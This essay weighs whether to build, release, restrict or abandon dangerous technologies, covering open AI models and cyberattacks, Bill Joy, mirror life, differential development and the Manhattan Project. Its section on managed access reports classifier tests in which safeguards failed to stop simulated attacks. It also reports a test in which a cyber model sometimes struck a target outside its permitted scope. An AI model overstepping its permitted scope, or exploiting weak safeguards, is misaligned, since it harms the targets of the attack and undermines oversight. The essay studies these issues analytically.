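On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim from a few weeks earlier that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He had also argued that little had changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's release. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April for anyone to download, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a "step change in risk".

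A surge of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how people work with software. He gave more credit to the safety advocates who had predicted instability, but still thought that some, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, had exaggerated. Wiblin had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

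Lambert discusses an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, whose staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. He points out that an attacker who finds such a flaw must still plant the website and wait for victims. But criminals have been luring people to malicious websites for decades, and the model did the part that used to need rare expertise.

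The surge in announcements doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because defenders may have been the first to find a flaw that becomes public. Lambert also saw the reported strain on emergency security teams as a sign of "the system working", but it could equally mean that the teams were close to their limit. His earlier claim had a similar weakness, since attackers may need more than a month to make use of a new model.

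### What a defender needs besides the model

More defenders help most when they are all protecting the same thing. If a volunteer finds a flaw in Firefox, the repair can protect everyone who uses the browser. But a thousand engineers guarding their own companies' networks do little to protect a hospital's. The hospital needs the tools, someone who knows how to use them, and enough time to act before an attack.

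Even with the tools an open model supplies, a hospital still needs an engineer with time to test a patch. Seger and colleagues note that even with ordinary open-source software, developers and users who build on it usually fail to install updates. Some don't know their software is out of date, and others find the new version doesn't work with the rest of their equipment.

Suppose a million organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and 95% of them fix it within a week. Attackers still have 50,000 targets, and could use AI to search for them automatically. The share of harm that defences prevent, *d* in the break-even condition, can then be fairly high even though some people have almost no protection.

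Zuckerberg predicts that superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", so that people can check that it is safe rather than wait for someone to find a flaw. That would be a good answer if it happened. Until then, he wants AI companies to help governments protect critical systems and to give them new models during training, so that they could repair flaws before the public release. Although he argues against withholding AI, he is proposing a short head start for some defenders, while a small business that runs nothing critical would have to wait.

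Advocates of openness reply that restricted access would leave small defenders even worse off. Zuckerberg argues that giving people cybersecurity capabilities is the way to protect the "long tail of systems", the many smaller systems that a few large institutions cannot secure on their own. If only approved users can have the best tools, a large bank will probably qualify before a volunteer who maintains free software, while a criminal may use a stolen model or one from abroad. Zuckerberg says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, relied on such models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. The experience of one AI company with expert staff is weak evidence that hospitals could do the same, but it does show that open models can help defenders in an emergency.

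The case for openness is strongest when attackers already have a model as good as the one a developer is considering releasing. The release then gives attackers little, and it may give small defenders something they could not get elsewhere. If the new model is much better than anything attackers have, releasing it strengthens both sides, but attackers can use it immediately while defenders are still testing and installing fixes. The argument therefore supports releasing models up to roughly the level attackers have already reached, but it is much weaker for the most advanced ones.

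## The case for not building it

Advocates of going first and advocates of openness disagree about who should hold a dangerous technology, but both expect somebody to build it. Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and developed much of the Berkeley version of Unix, thought people could decide not to. In April 2000, in the Wired essay that Kurzweil later answered, he asked his fellow engineers not to build some technologies.

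### Why Joy doubted that anyone could build a shield

Joy compared the weapons of the twentieth century with the newer fields of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. For a long time, building nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes usually needed large-scale work. Joy expected the newer technologies to need neither rare materials nor large-scale work, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a disaster. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

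Joy was most afraid of things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism can keep spreading after the person who released it has lost control. He had worked on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network. He expected the same process to do far more damage in the physical world.

Dangerous technology can cause a disaster without anyone being malicious. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. A careful developer could easily run such a business.

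He also doubted that shields would work. He told Walker that a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one of them, including viruses nobody had seen before. In the essay he quoted Arthur C. Clarke on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Clarke thought local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles, but called a national umbrella "nonsense". Joy feared that Drexler's active shield might attack the living world, much as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He thought shields against the other new technologies would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves.

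In terms of the break-even condition, Joy assumes that *d*, the share of harm that defences prevent, is close to zero. Building then does more harm than abstaining unless it makes malicious actors less likely to get the technology. This holds even if they are certain to get it without help. Drexler's plan could still meet the condition, because his leading force would use its lead to stop opponents from catching up.

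However, Joy's standard of perfection suits missiles better than diseases. A city has one chance to stop a nuclear warhead. An epidemic spreads over weeks or months and dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. A vaccine that protects most people can therefore be enough to end one.

### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy wanted people to restrict the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" in order to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. He did not list these technologies, but his examples suggest that he mainly meant self-copying machines and the means to engineer a plague, since he thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing.

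Joy took his precedent from the United States, which had given up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. By his account, the Americans realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. A careful developer who goes first may likewise do the difficult part of the work for people who could never have done it themselves. Joy called the American decision a "shining example", although the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that followed.

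To enforce relinquishment, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. They would cover companies' laboratories and computer networks, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered badly for it. He expected strong resistance because people would lose some privacy and freedom.

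Joy's account of the danger makes relinquishment look harder to enforce. If a small group can build a weapon without rare materials or a large facility, inspectors have to watch an enormous number of people. Enforcement is much easier while the technology is still expensive and difficult to build, but by Joy's account that is also when it is least frightening.

### A head start for the "good guys"

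In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) asked Joy whether he was more or less worried than when he wrote the essay. Joy replied that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made people pay attention, though perhaps without learning the right lessons. He said the technologies "won't stop themselves", so people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* picked this out as the interview's main point and agreed with it. Since Drexler had founded the institute, Joy might seem to have moved to Drexler's side of the debate.

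The rest of the interview makes that unlikely. Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written. He wanted scientists to police themselves, and objected that some of them wanted to put the gene sequences of pathogens online. He did not ask anyone to build a dangerous technology first. Slowing attackers down also gives defenders a head start, and most of what Joy recommended would slow them down. He had drafted a book of remedies but was holding it back because they didn't satisfy him, so it would be a mistake to treat one remark as a complete programme.

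Joy moved further from the essay over the next few years. In 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 flu virus, he and Kurzweil wrote a newspaper article, which the Foresight Institute quotes, asking for international agreements to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. When Huang interviewed him for *How much do we need to know?* (2006), Joy's venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation. He wanted antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly.

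In 2000 he had written that genetic engineering was too powerful to shield against in time. He evidently came to think that imperfect defences were worth spending a lot of money on. But he still wanted to restrict dangerous information, and most of the defences he was funding would also help against natural flu and could be developed without creating a new pathogen.

### When nobody can control the system

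Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) even if nobody misuses it. On the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that developers do not know how to make an AI that does what they intend. People would normally learn this through trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a serious error with a superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but were running a machine that scientists understood. Nobody understands how an advanced AI system works inside well enough to write such a manual.

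It follows that the builder's intentions do not matter. An AI's preferences, they write, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

Defences against criminals and hostile states do not address this objection, because a bank could repair every flaw in its software without making the developer's own AI any easier to control. Accepting the objection therefore means raising *G*, the harm that the careful developer causes, and leaving *d* unchanged.

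With the starting numbers for the break-even condition, the expected loss from abstaining was 60, and defences had to prevent 31% of the malicious actor's harm. If 100 stands for a total catastrophe and the careful developer has a 30% chance of causing one, *G* is 30 and the share that defences must prevent rises to 62.5%. If the chance is above 60%, even perfect defences cannot justify building.

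Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance close to 100%. The expected harm from building would then be about 100, and the expected harm from abstaining could be no higher than 100, even if someone else were certain to build. On those numbers, a careful developer would gain nothing by racing.

This conclusion holds only if care makes almost no difference. Suppose a careless company would lose control of its AI nine times in ten and a careful one three times in ten. If one of the two is certain to build, everyone should hope it is the careful one. Anthropic's "calculated bet" depends on such a gap, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares give AI researchers "almost no chance of success". Someone who accepts the gap might still prefer that neither company build anything until the odds improve.

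Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that the race has to continue. They write that stopping might not be very hard, because the main obstacle is that world leaders do not recognise the danger. But a leader who recognised it could still doubt that other governments would stop.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to stop a technology, *mirror life*, before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things have a mirror-image form, as a left hand mirrors a right. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make the reversed forms, and some are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would consist entirely of reversed molecules, and the most plausible first example is a bacterium.

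Some scientists used to look forward to mirror organisms. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that these organisms would be safely contained because they would not interact with other living things, so industry could use them without worrying about infection.

In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists warned that this separation could be what made them dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) and an accompanying 299-page technical report describe a bacterium that immune systems might not recognise and natural predators might not be able to eat. It could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. It could also spread through soil and water, so treating patients would not be enough to end the outbreak. Jack Szostak, a Nobel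 laureate who helped write the report, told Zimmer (2024) that the consequences "could be globally disastrous".

Common Dreams reports that Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had been trying to create a mirror cell but "changed track" in 2023. Several of her colleagues had also considered mirror organisms a long-term goal. The group said they were initially sceptical of the danger. Scientists seldom have much reason to exaggerate the risks of their own projects, so the group's change of mind deserves some weight.

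They asked researchers not to create mirror life "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", as quoted in *Creating mirror life forms could pose 'extraordinary dangers'*. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. They also asked funders to announce that they would not pay for it. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms might be possible within 10 to 30 years.

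The authors then founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan. Researchers have also met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026.

Governments have done less. On 28 July 2026 the United States published a policy against dangerous research on pathogens. A footnote prohibits creating mirror organisms, as Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, published three days later, that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They may have finished writing before the American policy appeared, but a footnote in one country's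 rules is still a limited response to a global threat.

RAND also published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. It advises the United States to work with China from the start, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. An agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, and secrecy would not work because the materials are available worldwide.

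### Dissent, and the question of defences

The published dissent has been fairly mild. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has concentrated on the dangers when there are also exciting opportunities. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. This uncertainty is hard to resolve because the most direct test would be to make the organism. RAND expects that some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risks.

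The case against making mirror organisms has persuaded people who disagree about other dangerous research. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) apply a test they had developed for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The test is whether the research is needed to protect humanity from a significant threat, whether suitable experts have weighed the benefits and risks, and whether the risks can be minimised. They conclude that making mirror organisms fails this test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, welcomes the conclusion but accuses the pair of inconsistency, because he thinks the pathogen experiments they have supported fail the same test.

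There is less agreement about whether to prepare defences. *Computational Perspectives on Amoxicillin and Staphylococcus Aureus in Mirror Life* calls for prompt work on countermeasures because researchers may soon overcome the technical obstacles to making mirror microbes. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect them. But RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) calls prevention "the only reliable defense", and Parker and colleagues report that scientists fear mirror bacteria could spread faster than society could develop and distribute countermeasures.

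Both sides could be right, because an unreliable defence may still save many lives. They differ more sharply over when research on the organisms themselves could resume. *Computational Perspectives* opposes further steps towards mirror life until scientists have effective containment strategies, which implies that the work could continue afterwards. Adamala and colleagues want evidence that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A drug that cured people would not satisfy them if forests and crops remained unprotected.

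Defensive research could also bring mirror life closer, because useful mirror molecules are potential building blocks for an organism. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict. Computer modelling seems a reasonable place for defensive work to start, because it produces no new biological material. According to Wain-Hobson, the American policy generally allows purely computational work unless it involves what the government calls an entity of concern.

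### Does a ban bind only the scrupulous?

The usual objection to this, which Kurzweil (2000) made to Joy, is that responsible people will obey a ban and dangerous people will ignore it. That is a serious problem if the dangerous people can do the work themselves. But for now, very few people could make progress towards a mirror bacterium, which would take major scientific advances and a large investment. Some of the leading experts have asked for the work to stop. If they and their funders hold back, they lower *p*, the malicious actor's chance of getting the technology, or at least delay its rise.

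If careful developers succeeded in making a mirror organism, they might greatly raise the chance of misuse. RAND warns that once such an organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. But today's experts will not always be the only people capable of making one. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing the technology closer.

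Some bans are also easier to enforce than others. Joy argued that verification gets harder as forbidden work looks more like permitted work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure. Inspectors could find the huge data centres where developers train the largest AI models, although a copy of the finished model is easy to hide. A ban on mirror life would be hard to enforce because legitimate drug research uses some of the same molecules and, according to RAND, there would probably be few reliable early warning signs. The Straits Times commentary recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would help most if suppliers everywhere took part.

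People also lose less if they stop early. A biologist who gives up on mirror cells can work on ordinary synthetic ones, and drug companies can keep their mirror molecules. But AI companies already have investors, customers and thousands of employees who would lose a great deal if development stopped. A project that is nearly finished is also hard to stop, as Joy observed. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought momentum was the most likely reason.

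The drawback of stopping early is that people have to rely on forecasts. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not come. A broad ban on nanotechnology would have deprived the world of useful materials and medicines to prevent a machine that nobody was close to building. Adamala and colleagues ask for something much narrower, and would drop it if the evidence changed. But their example can't yet show that restraint works, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway.

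## The case for building only the protective parts

The biologists who want nobody to make a mirror bacterium would still let chemists make mirror molecules. Supporters of *differential technology development* want people to draw such distinctions deliberately, across all of technology. They would speed up work that protects people and slow down work that endangers them, so that the protection arrives first.

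### Changing the order of inventions

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early example of the protective approach in the followers of Mo Zi, a Chinese philosopher of the Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

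The modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. He returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

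*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* borrows Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn without knowing which are dangerous, and adds that some inventions change the risk of others. The essay assumes that people would be safe if they discovered every possible technology at once, and that only certain orders of discovery are dangerous. For example, a fast way of making vaccines is far more useful before an engineered virus appears than after. The assumption is a large one, though, because it means that every dangerous technology has some other technology that protects against it.

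Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), turned the idea into advice for governments and funders. They distinguish *risk-increasing* technologies from several kinds that reduce risk. A *safety* technology makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, such as a built-in check that stops a DNA-printing machine from making dangerous sequences. A *defensive* technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from what someone might do with the machine, without changing the machine. They also count low-risk *substitutes*, such as low-emission energy in place of coal.

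Safety technologies work only if whoever holds the dangerous technology cooperates. A careless laboratory may welcome a safety check on its DNA printer, but a terrorist will try to remove it. A vaccine, by contrast, works without the attacker's cooperation. Safety technologies can also make a dangerous technology more attractive, since more people will buy a machine that seems safe.

To apply the principle, people have to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and suggest using research funding, regulation and philanthropy. They cite climate policy as a precedent, because governments have favoured low-emission technologies. But by then scientists had measured the harm from fossil fuels for decades, whereas Joy's forecast about assemblers shows how hard it is to judge a machine that nobody has built.

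Good foresight makes the break-even condition much easier to meet. Suppose a defence does no harm itself and gives attackers no useful knowledge. Then *G* is zero and *q* equals *p*, so the share of harm that defences must prevent to break even is zero. Even a weak defence does some good, although the money might do more good if spent on a better one.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a more political version, which he called "d/acc", in an essay titled *My techno-optimism*, which imToken dates to 27 November 2023. According to Unchained, "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin complained that both sides in the argument over AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

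Buterin cares about who controls a defence as well as whether it works. He prefers a vaccine that many factories can make to a global surveillance system that looks for bioterrorists, even if both would save the same number of lives. He also thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. The event page for *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists computer security, biological defence, decentralised AI and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out what is true.

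According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*, Buterin reviewed progress a year after the first essay, under the longer name of decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He restated the position on 10 February 2026 in a post about Ethereum and AI, which OneKey's *Vitalik Revisited Ethereum × AI* (2026) describes as a case against "indiscriminate acceleration". According to bitbank's *Vitalik氏、AI共生時代のイーサリアム構想を更新*, the post focuses on practical, near-term projects such as checking code, helping AI agents trade with one another and making prediction markets more efficient. Checking code is plainly defensive, but prediction markets relate much less directly to protection from a catastrophe, and none of these projects would stop a biological virus.

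### How managed access works

AI companies have tried to separate protection from harm by choosing their customers. Anthropic and OpenAI use managed access for computer security, which gives only vetted users the most dangerous capabilities. CNA reported that in October 2026 Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into one Cyber Verification Program. Through one of those schemes, Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given its Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software, and those organisations then found more than 100,000 flaws.

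Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and OpenAI has two in its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing *exploits* (code that uses a flaw to attack) |
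| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same kind of testing on power grids, flight systems and payments between banks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits, advanced research on flaws |

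Applicants to Anthropic must first prove their identity. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their registration details. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they do this work for a living. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for instance, needs at least two certified testers and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

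Approved users get Anthropic's strongest models with fewer blocks. Programs called *classifiers* normally check requests and interrupt work that looks dangerous, and Anthropic relaxes them according to the user's tier. In every tier, it still prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage, and its biology safeguards stay the same.

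Anthropic then monitors what users do. It normally requires users to let Anthropic keep their data, so that automated systems can flag possible misuse and people can review the flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention, which leaves Anthropic less to examine later. Users must also secure their accounts, because a criminal with a stolen login can bypass the vetting.

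Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated, multi-stage cyberattacks five times each under each set of safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt when the user had no special access. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

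That is a success rate of 68%, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives 67.6% for the model with no safeguards at all. So on this test, Red Team Access did not hinder an attacker who had been admitted. Nearly all the protection at that tier has to come from choosing honest customers and noticing when one misbehaves. Anthropic says the results make it confident that it can share these skills safely, but the results can't show whether its reviewers would recognise a dishonest applicant.

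OpenAI's figures show a sharper divide. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% under normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Blue makes so little difference because it removes the filters around the model, but the model itself is still trained to refuse such requests. Blue users therefore get more help with defence but very little with attack.

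Some security researchers have complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI has argued against limiting access to a very small number of partners, saying that attackers will not wait. But it released its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, first to selected Red customers, who need separate approval to use it.

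Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its users did not intend. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber by putting a tempting target outside the permitted area. The model left the target alone in 99.93% of tests, and in all of them when it had safety instructions, according to Help Net Security. At the 99.93% rate, an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day could still break the rules fairly often.

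Managed access mixes two positions. Anthropic and OpenAI build the whole capability, including the offensive part, and then try to distribute only its protective use. They take on all the risks of theft and accident that come with going first. A stricter follower of Bostrom could reasonably object that they have accelerated a dangerous technology and are now limiting who can use it.

### Testing the screens for synthetic DNA

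One biosecurity study comes closer to building only the protection. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use screening software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), researchers led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft tested whether this software would recognise a dangerous protein after an AI tool had redesigned it.

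The team used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. They then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the suppliers' screening software, which could not reliably detect the variants.

Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with the developers of the screening software, some of whom became co-authors. The developers improved the software and sent the improvements to suppliers. On average, the new versions caught about 97% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to work, though some of those variants might be harmless. The remaining 3% could still matter, because an attacker may need only one. The improvements also don't help if a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

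The article describes the weakness, but the team withheld the data and code that would be most useful to an attacker. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to them. Researchers who want the material have to say who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it, and experts review each request. Unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, the nonprofit does not sell what it guards, so it loses no revenue by refusing a request.

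Wittmann and colleagues had to produce examples of what the defence was supposed to stop in order to improve it. The risk was fairly low because the AI tools were already public, the examples existed only as data, and the fix was a software update. A team that had to grow a new pathogen to test a vaccine would have none of these advantages.

### Can anyone separate the protective part?

Critics object that many capabilities cannot be separated into protective and harmful parts. For example, an engineer often has to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. An AI model that was bad at attacking would probably also be bad at identifying which flaws to fix.

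Defenders of the position can reply that developers do not have to separate a model's protective abilities from its dangerous ones if they can share only its protective outputs. Anthropic allows approved security firms to run its models on a customer's systems, provided that the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, and never gives the model instructions. Even so, a skilled attacker can sometimes find the original flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one, which endangers anyone who has not yet installed the repair.

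Supporters of this approach can also point to technologies that hardly help attackers. Better ventilation removes viruses from a school's air whether they came from nature or a laboratory, and nobody could use it to start an epidemic. Programming languages that rule out whole classes of error make software harder to attack without revealing any particular flaw. Funders could spend a great deal on technologies like these before they had to consider ones that might help attackers more.

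This reply is strongest as advice about what to fund next. It is much less helpful to a company that has just trained a general-purpose AI model and found it is good at hacking. Nobody designed that ability as a separate part, so there may be no protective version to build. The company can withhold the model or manage access to it, but that choice depends on the same judgements about rivals and head starts that divide the other positions.

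### When attack is cheap

Another objection, which applies mainly to Buterin, is that a decentralised defence may fail however well people build it if attacks become cheap enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand groups each attempt one attack and defences stop 99.9% of attempts. On average one attack would still succeed, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one would. Even a defence this good might not be enough if a single success could kill millions.

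Buterin's supporters can answer that a successful attack does not have to become a catastrophe. If buildings have clean air and hospitals have rapid tests, an engineered virus that gets past the first defence will infect fewer people and spread more slowly. This is a good answer for most diseases, but such measures would not help much against a nuclear weapon or an organism that spread through soil and crops.

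Defenders can also make attacks harder, as DNA screening tries to do. But screening gives suppliers the power to refuse customers, and somebody has to write the list of dangerous sequences. Managed access goes further, since a foreign bank that wants Anthropic's highest tier depends on a review involving the US government. These may be sensible precautions, but they are hard to reconcile with a philosophy that distrusts small groups with opaque power. People who favour differential development without insisting on decentralisation can accept them much more easily.

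Buterin has partly conceded the point about AI. In his January 2025 review, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, in case defences were not ready in time. His proposal would divide the authority to do this among several bodies, but it would still create enormous central control.

Sandbrink and his co-authors need no such exception, because delaying dangerous technologies is already half of their principle. They can recommend delay alone where no defence will work. Governments would then need agreements and inspections like the ones Joy wanted, but for fewer technologies.

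## Would someone worse have built it anyway?

Delaying a dangerous technology protects nobody if a rival builds it during the delay. People who want careful developers to go first generally expect this to happen, and much of their case depends on that forecast. In the break-even condition, the forecast is *p*, the chance that a malicious actor gets the technology even if the careful developer abstains. Governments made similar forecasts about atomic and biological weapons in the twentieth century, and historians can now compare them with what the rivals were doing.

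### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. By April 1939 the German government had started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports, as Quinn (2014) recounts in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Physicists who had fled the Nazis knew how able their former colleagues were. IEER's *always the target* names Leo Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe among the émigrés who joined the American bomb project above all to get the bomb before Germany did.

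Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, decided that the Allies needed an atomic bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. In a 1985 essay, which the blog post *leaving manhatten project* (2005) quotes, he recalled that he had never imagined using it, "not even against the Germans". Unlike a vaccine or a software patch, a bomb can protect against another bomb only by making an enemy afraid to use it.

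In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the Americans expected to have any. He assumed, without any intelligence about the German programme, that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, and he was largely right about the physics. But at about the time the Americans decided to start building a bomb, the Germans concluded that the job was too big to finish during the war and kept only a modest research programme.

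Some people have credited the German physicists with holding back on purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), a personal essay by the federation's president, Jeremy Stone, describes them as quietly playing down the possibility of a bomb to keep it from Hitler. If so, a few scientists under a dictatorship lowered *p* by refusing to help. But Bernstein and Cassidy, writing about the German physicists whom the Allies interned, call this a "self-serving story" that the internees came up with after hearing about Hiroshima. The internees had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, which doesn't fit well with holding back on purpose.

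The Allies learned gradually that Germany was far from building a bomb. British intelligence concluded in 1943 that the German project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not dismiss the possibility while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. The US Army had set up the Alsos mission in 1943, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the armies across Europe, seizing documents and questioning physicists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research.

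Groves had a point, since failing to find a secret project doesn't prove there isn't one. But anyone could say the same about almost any rival at any time. In 1939, physicists had good reason to think *p* was high. By the end of 1944 there was much better evidence that it was low, but the Manhattan Project was bigger than ever. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

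### Rotblat leaves

At dinner in March 1944, in the Los Alamos house where Rotblat was staying, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt "the sense of betrayal of an ally" (*Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay). He stayed for several more months because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut (passage from Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*). When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

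Rotblat later described why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. Most often, they told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were correct. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. For some, a new fear also replaced the old one. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, worry about a German bomb was already fading in 1943, and many scientists had begun to worry about the world after the war.

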